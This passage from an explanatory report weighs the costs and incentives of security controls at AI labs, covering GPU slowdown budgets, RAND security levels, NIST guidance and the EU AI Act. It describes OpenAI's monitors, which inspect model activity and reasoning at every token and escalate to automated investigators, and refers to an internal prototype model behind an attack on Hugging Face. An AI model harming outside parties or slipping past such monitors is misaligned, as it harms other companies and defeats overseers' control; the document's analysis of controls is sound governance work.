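|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $2 | 5% | $8.8 million | $6.7 million | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | $2 | 1% | $1.8 million | $6.7 million | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | $2 | 15% | $26.3 million | $6.7 million | 3.9 |
| 10,000 | $4 | 5% | $17.5 million | $13.4 million | 1.3 |
| 100,000 | $2 | 5% | $87.6 million | $67.2 million | 1.3 |

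The last column depends on the size of the slowdown, not on the price of a GPU or the size of the cluster, which raise both costs equally. A 5% slowdown uses up about 18 days of cluster time a year, while the shutdown uses up 14. At 1%, preventing one shutdown every four years is enough to make up for the lost time.

Lost GPU time therefore can't justify a 5% slowdown by itself. The justification has to come from preventing theft, corrupted research or harm to other people. The next table shows how much the controls would have to reduce each danger to be worth $8.8 million a year.

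| Harm | Assumed loss | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage on the scale of ByteDance's court claim | $1.1 million | Eight incidents a year |
| False results that mislead half the cluster's work for three months | $21.9 million | 40 percentage points off the yearly risk |
| Theft of a model that cost $200 million to train | $200 million | 4.4 points |
| Theft that costs the company $1 billion in lost business | $1 billion | 0.9 points |

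The $200 million figure comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Training cost is only a rough measure of the loss from a theft, because the company still has its model. It loses its lead over whoever now has a copy, and that lead could be worth much more than the training cost or almost nothing.

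Harm to others doesn't appear in a lab's budget unless somebody makes the lab pay for it. Suppose stricter controls cost $8.8 million a year and would save the lab an expected $5 million and outsiders, such as Hugging Face, another $10 million. Together, the lab and the outsiders would be $6.2 million better off, but the lab alone would be $3.8 million worse off. A lab that looks only at its own accounts would therefore leave the controls off.

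The budget also leaves out time. A 5% slowdown makes a six-month training run finish about nine days late. Executives who believe a rival is weeks behind may care more about those nine days than about $8.8 million.

However, many of the controls in earlier sections barely slow a GPU down. Limiting which GPUs a job can open, hiding users' processes from each other and giving each program its own credential mostly take staff time. At a company with 10,000 GPUs, a full-time engineer for this work would cost a tiny fraction of the GPU bill, so expense can't explain why a rich lab would leave these controls off.

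### What OpenAI's new controls cost

After its 2026 incident, OpenAI published some of the few real figures on the resources a lab needs for controls. It estimated in August that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference (running a model to produce output) it monitors, though this varies a lot between workloads. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, which is a word or part of one. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning and need more computing power.

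This is much more than the 5% in the budget, but it applies to only part of a cluster's work. If monitored inference took up 10% of the GPU time in the example, monitoring would add 2%, or $3.5 million a year. At 30%, it would add 6%, or $10.5 million. The share could be high in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its scores on many attempts at a task, because each attempt requires inference. OpenAI has said it will not bill customers for the monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

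Responding to alarms is cheaper than a 5% slowdown. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, a second 30-minute limit, for ruling out a false alarm, starts once the alert is sent. Stopping a 10,000-GPU run for an hour wastes $20,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. A lab could do that 438 times a year, more than once a day, before it lost as much as it would from the slowdown. Real interruptions cost somewhat more, because the run also loses its progress since the last checkpoint and the lab has to keep someone on call at night.

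The pauses were more disruptive. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then went through the workloads one at a time. It also paused, for two weeks, reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. On August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while smaller-scale training continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that many workloads involving Astra, an unreleased model, were also waiting for safer environments.

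OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no amount. The actual cost could be lower than the $6.7 million for two idle weeks, because OpenAI could use the GPUs for other work during the pause, or far higher if the pause delayed a product. Some of the expense probably came from adding the controls late, since engineers had to examine and move work that was already under way.

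### Openness, trust and speed

Many AI researchers trained at universities, where people share code, discuss unfinished work and gain status by publishing, and they bring those habits to the labs. Harris and Harris write that they were receiving updates on companies' confidential training runs as early as 2020, when they were independent researchers, and that leaks remain extremely common.

Trust in colleagues also keeps controls loose. Researchers often recommend people they already know for jobs, and asking a friend to justify a login can feel like an accusation. A lab can follow good industry practice and still have little protection against its own employees. RAND's level 2, for example, doesn't cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

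Former employees told Harris and Harris that poor controls at many labs began with a preference for speed over security. The preference makes sense for an ordinary start-up, which at worst fails and could gain enormously by moving fast and fixing mistakes later. This reasoning does not hold when a mistake can damage other companies or release a dangerous model. It also works badly for research results, because a corrupted experiment may never produce an error for anybody to fix.

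The benefits of speed are also easier to see than the benefits of access controls. A manager notices when a researcher loses an afternoon waiting for access, but not when a permission rule stops someone from overwriting a dataset.

### How competition pulls both ways

A former OpenAI researcher suggested to Harris and Harris that security is weak because the company's leaders, though aware of the risk, expect little punishment for bad security and could lose everything by falling behind. The researcher called this a guess and claimed no direct knowledge of the leaders' thinking. Even if the guess is wrong, the incentive is real, because a lab that slows down alone loses time that its rivals can use. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, The Next Web reported.

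Competition can also make labs stricter. In 2025 OpenAI tightened its control of sensitive information and its vetting of staff, and sped up these changes after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model that January, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). McKay, in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, describes fingerprint scanners, offline computers, and a policy called "information tenting", which limits who may see sensitive algorithms and who may discuss projects in shared spaces. City AM reported that the policy separated even senior staff from each other, depending on the project. All three accounts are based on one Financial Times report, which relied on unnamed people close to the company.

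A year later, many of OpenAI's research jobs still shared one credential for the package service. Fear of rivals gives a lab a reason to stop people from reading its secrets. Labs have no comparable commercial reason to guard against tampering, for example by checking which programs can write to a shared service, because a competitor doesn't gain a copy of anything when a lab's own experiments go wrong.

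### Who can stop the work

If someone else has the final say, security staff can only recommend controls. In RAND's scale, a security team with the power to refuse compromises on security first appears at level 4. A lab could therefore have everything on RAND's list for level 3, including a programme against insider threats, and still let a research manager overrule the security team.

The former OpenAI researcher's story about the two flaws would fit this pattern. People had found and reported the problems, but nobody who thought they were urgent had the authority to fix them.

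OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve its restart. It is also building tools to end evaluations automatically if the people on call don't respond. These promises suggest that the earlier rules were unclear. An on-call engineer who isn't sure whether they may stop an expensive experiment will find it easier to let it continue.

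### The case for openness inside a lab

Strict controls have drawbacks that don't show up in a GPU budget, and some of them harm safety. The most serious concern is compartments, which restrict each project's information to the people who work on it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of how to protect research ideas, treats compartments as the central principle. But it also acknowledges that AI researchers often have to combine ideas from several areas, which becomes very hard if nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments.

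Forty researchers who can all talk freely form 780 possible pairs. If the lab divides them into four compartments of ten, only 180 of those pairs can still talk freely. Most of the lost conversations would have been useless, but one might have been between the person who noticed an odd result and the person who could explain it.

Openness can also help expose problems. A chance look at a colleague's machine led to the discovery at ByteDance, and the former OpenAI researcher learned of one of the two flaws because testers had recorded it where other staff could read it. Stricter compartments could make such discoveries rarer and keep more warnings within one team, as happened to one at OpenAI in May 2026.

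Strict rules may also hinder safety researchers more than others. These researchers need to examine unreleased models, run dangerous tests and read other teams' training data, which are the activities such rules restrict first. OpenAI seems to have recognised this, because it moved safety and alignment work to its new environments before other research.

These are good arguments for letting people read and discuss each other's work, but much weaker ones for letting people change it. A researcher can learn a lot from a colleague's code without permission to edit the copy that the colleague's jobs will load, and can ask questions without a shared credential. Giving broad read access but restricting write access would keep most of the benefits of openness while preventing much of the tampering described in earlier sections.

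Theft is a harder problem because a thief needs only read access. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about how many people should have access to model weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others thought this was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. As a compromise, RAND suggests an interface that lets researchers use the weights without copying them. Harris and Harris favour far stricter security but accept that it can slow research, and they want investment in tools that make secure work more convenient.

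The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted were similarly divided over the most restrictive measures. They mostly agreed that strong protection was needed against the most capable attackers and that it would be expensive. They disagreed about whether it was worth the disruption for a particular organisation, which depends on what the lab has to protect. A team studying a small public model has little reason to accept rules designed for unreleased weights.

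### What outside rules require

RAND's five levels are the most common reference point for AI labs. They describe what it would take to stop attackers of increasing skill:

| Level | Meant to stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | All copies of the weights on a few restricted, monitored systems |
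| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Approval by several people for sensitive access; regular manual checks of that access; an insider-threat programme |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Logs protected by hardware; limits on how fast data can leave; a security team that need not give way |
| 5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use |

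RAND wrote in 2024 that security level 5 was not yet possible. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since begun to set out detailed requirements for that level, and it calls for datacentre standards designed to protect productivity as well as security.

The levels cover only part of the problem, because RAND designed them to prevent the theft of weights and set aside tampering with models as a separate subject. Even at level 4, software only has to meet SLSA Level 3, which doesn't require a second person to approve every change. A lab could therefore reach a high level and still let one researcher alter the scoring library that everyone else uses.

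NIST, the US standards agency, gives broader guidance. Its 2024 publication on high-performance computing, SP 800-223, divides a cluster into four zones (login, management, computing and storage) so that administrators can protect each one differently. Another NIST publication, SP 800-171, forms part of RAND's level 3. It requires least privilege, logs that trace actions to individual users and are protected against alteration, and approval of system changes. These requirements are close to this field's standard list of controls, but they don't specifically require a colleague to review research code.

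The European Union's AI Act places security duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. Companies that follow it are expected to protect unreleased weights from insiders as well as outsiders by limiting and monitoring access and reviewing the software that can reach the weights. Like RAND's levels, the Code focuses more on weights than on the everyday files and libraries of a research cluster.

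### Whether the rules change the incentive

Labs face no penalty for failing to meet RAND's security levels, and RAND says the levels don't dictate how much security a lab should have. NIST's guidance is also voluntary for most private companies, though SP 800-171 can become binding through government contracts. A security team arguing for a control can still cite these documents as an outside standard instead of relying on its own opinion, but that doesn't make the control any cheaper.

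The AI Act has more force because it allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million. If controls slowed that company's work by 5%, at a cost of $8.8 million a year, they would pay for themselves by cutting the yearly chance of the maximum fine by about three percentage points. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, so the real incentive is probably weaker.

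A lab can also be fined only if someone discovers the breach. Inspectors can read a company's policy much more easily than they can check whether 1,000 nodes follow it, and a lab can describe its approval process accurately without revealing how many exceptions it grants. The law has at least prompted some disclosure. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for models covered by the Act, and OpenAI warns that this framework may define catastrophic risk differently from its own safety framework.

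The Act applies less clearly to internal research, because its duties mainly concern models that companies put on the European market. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.
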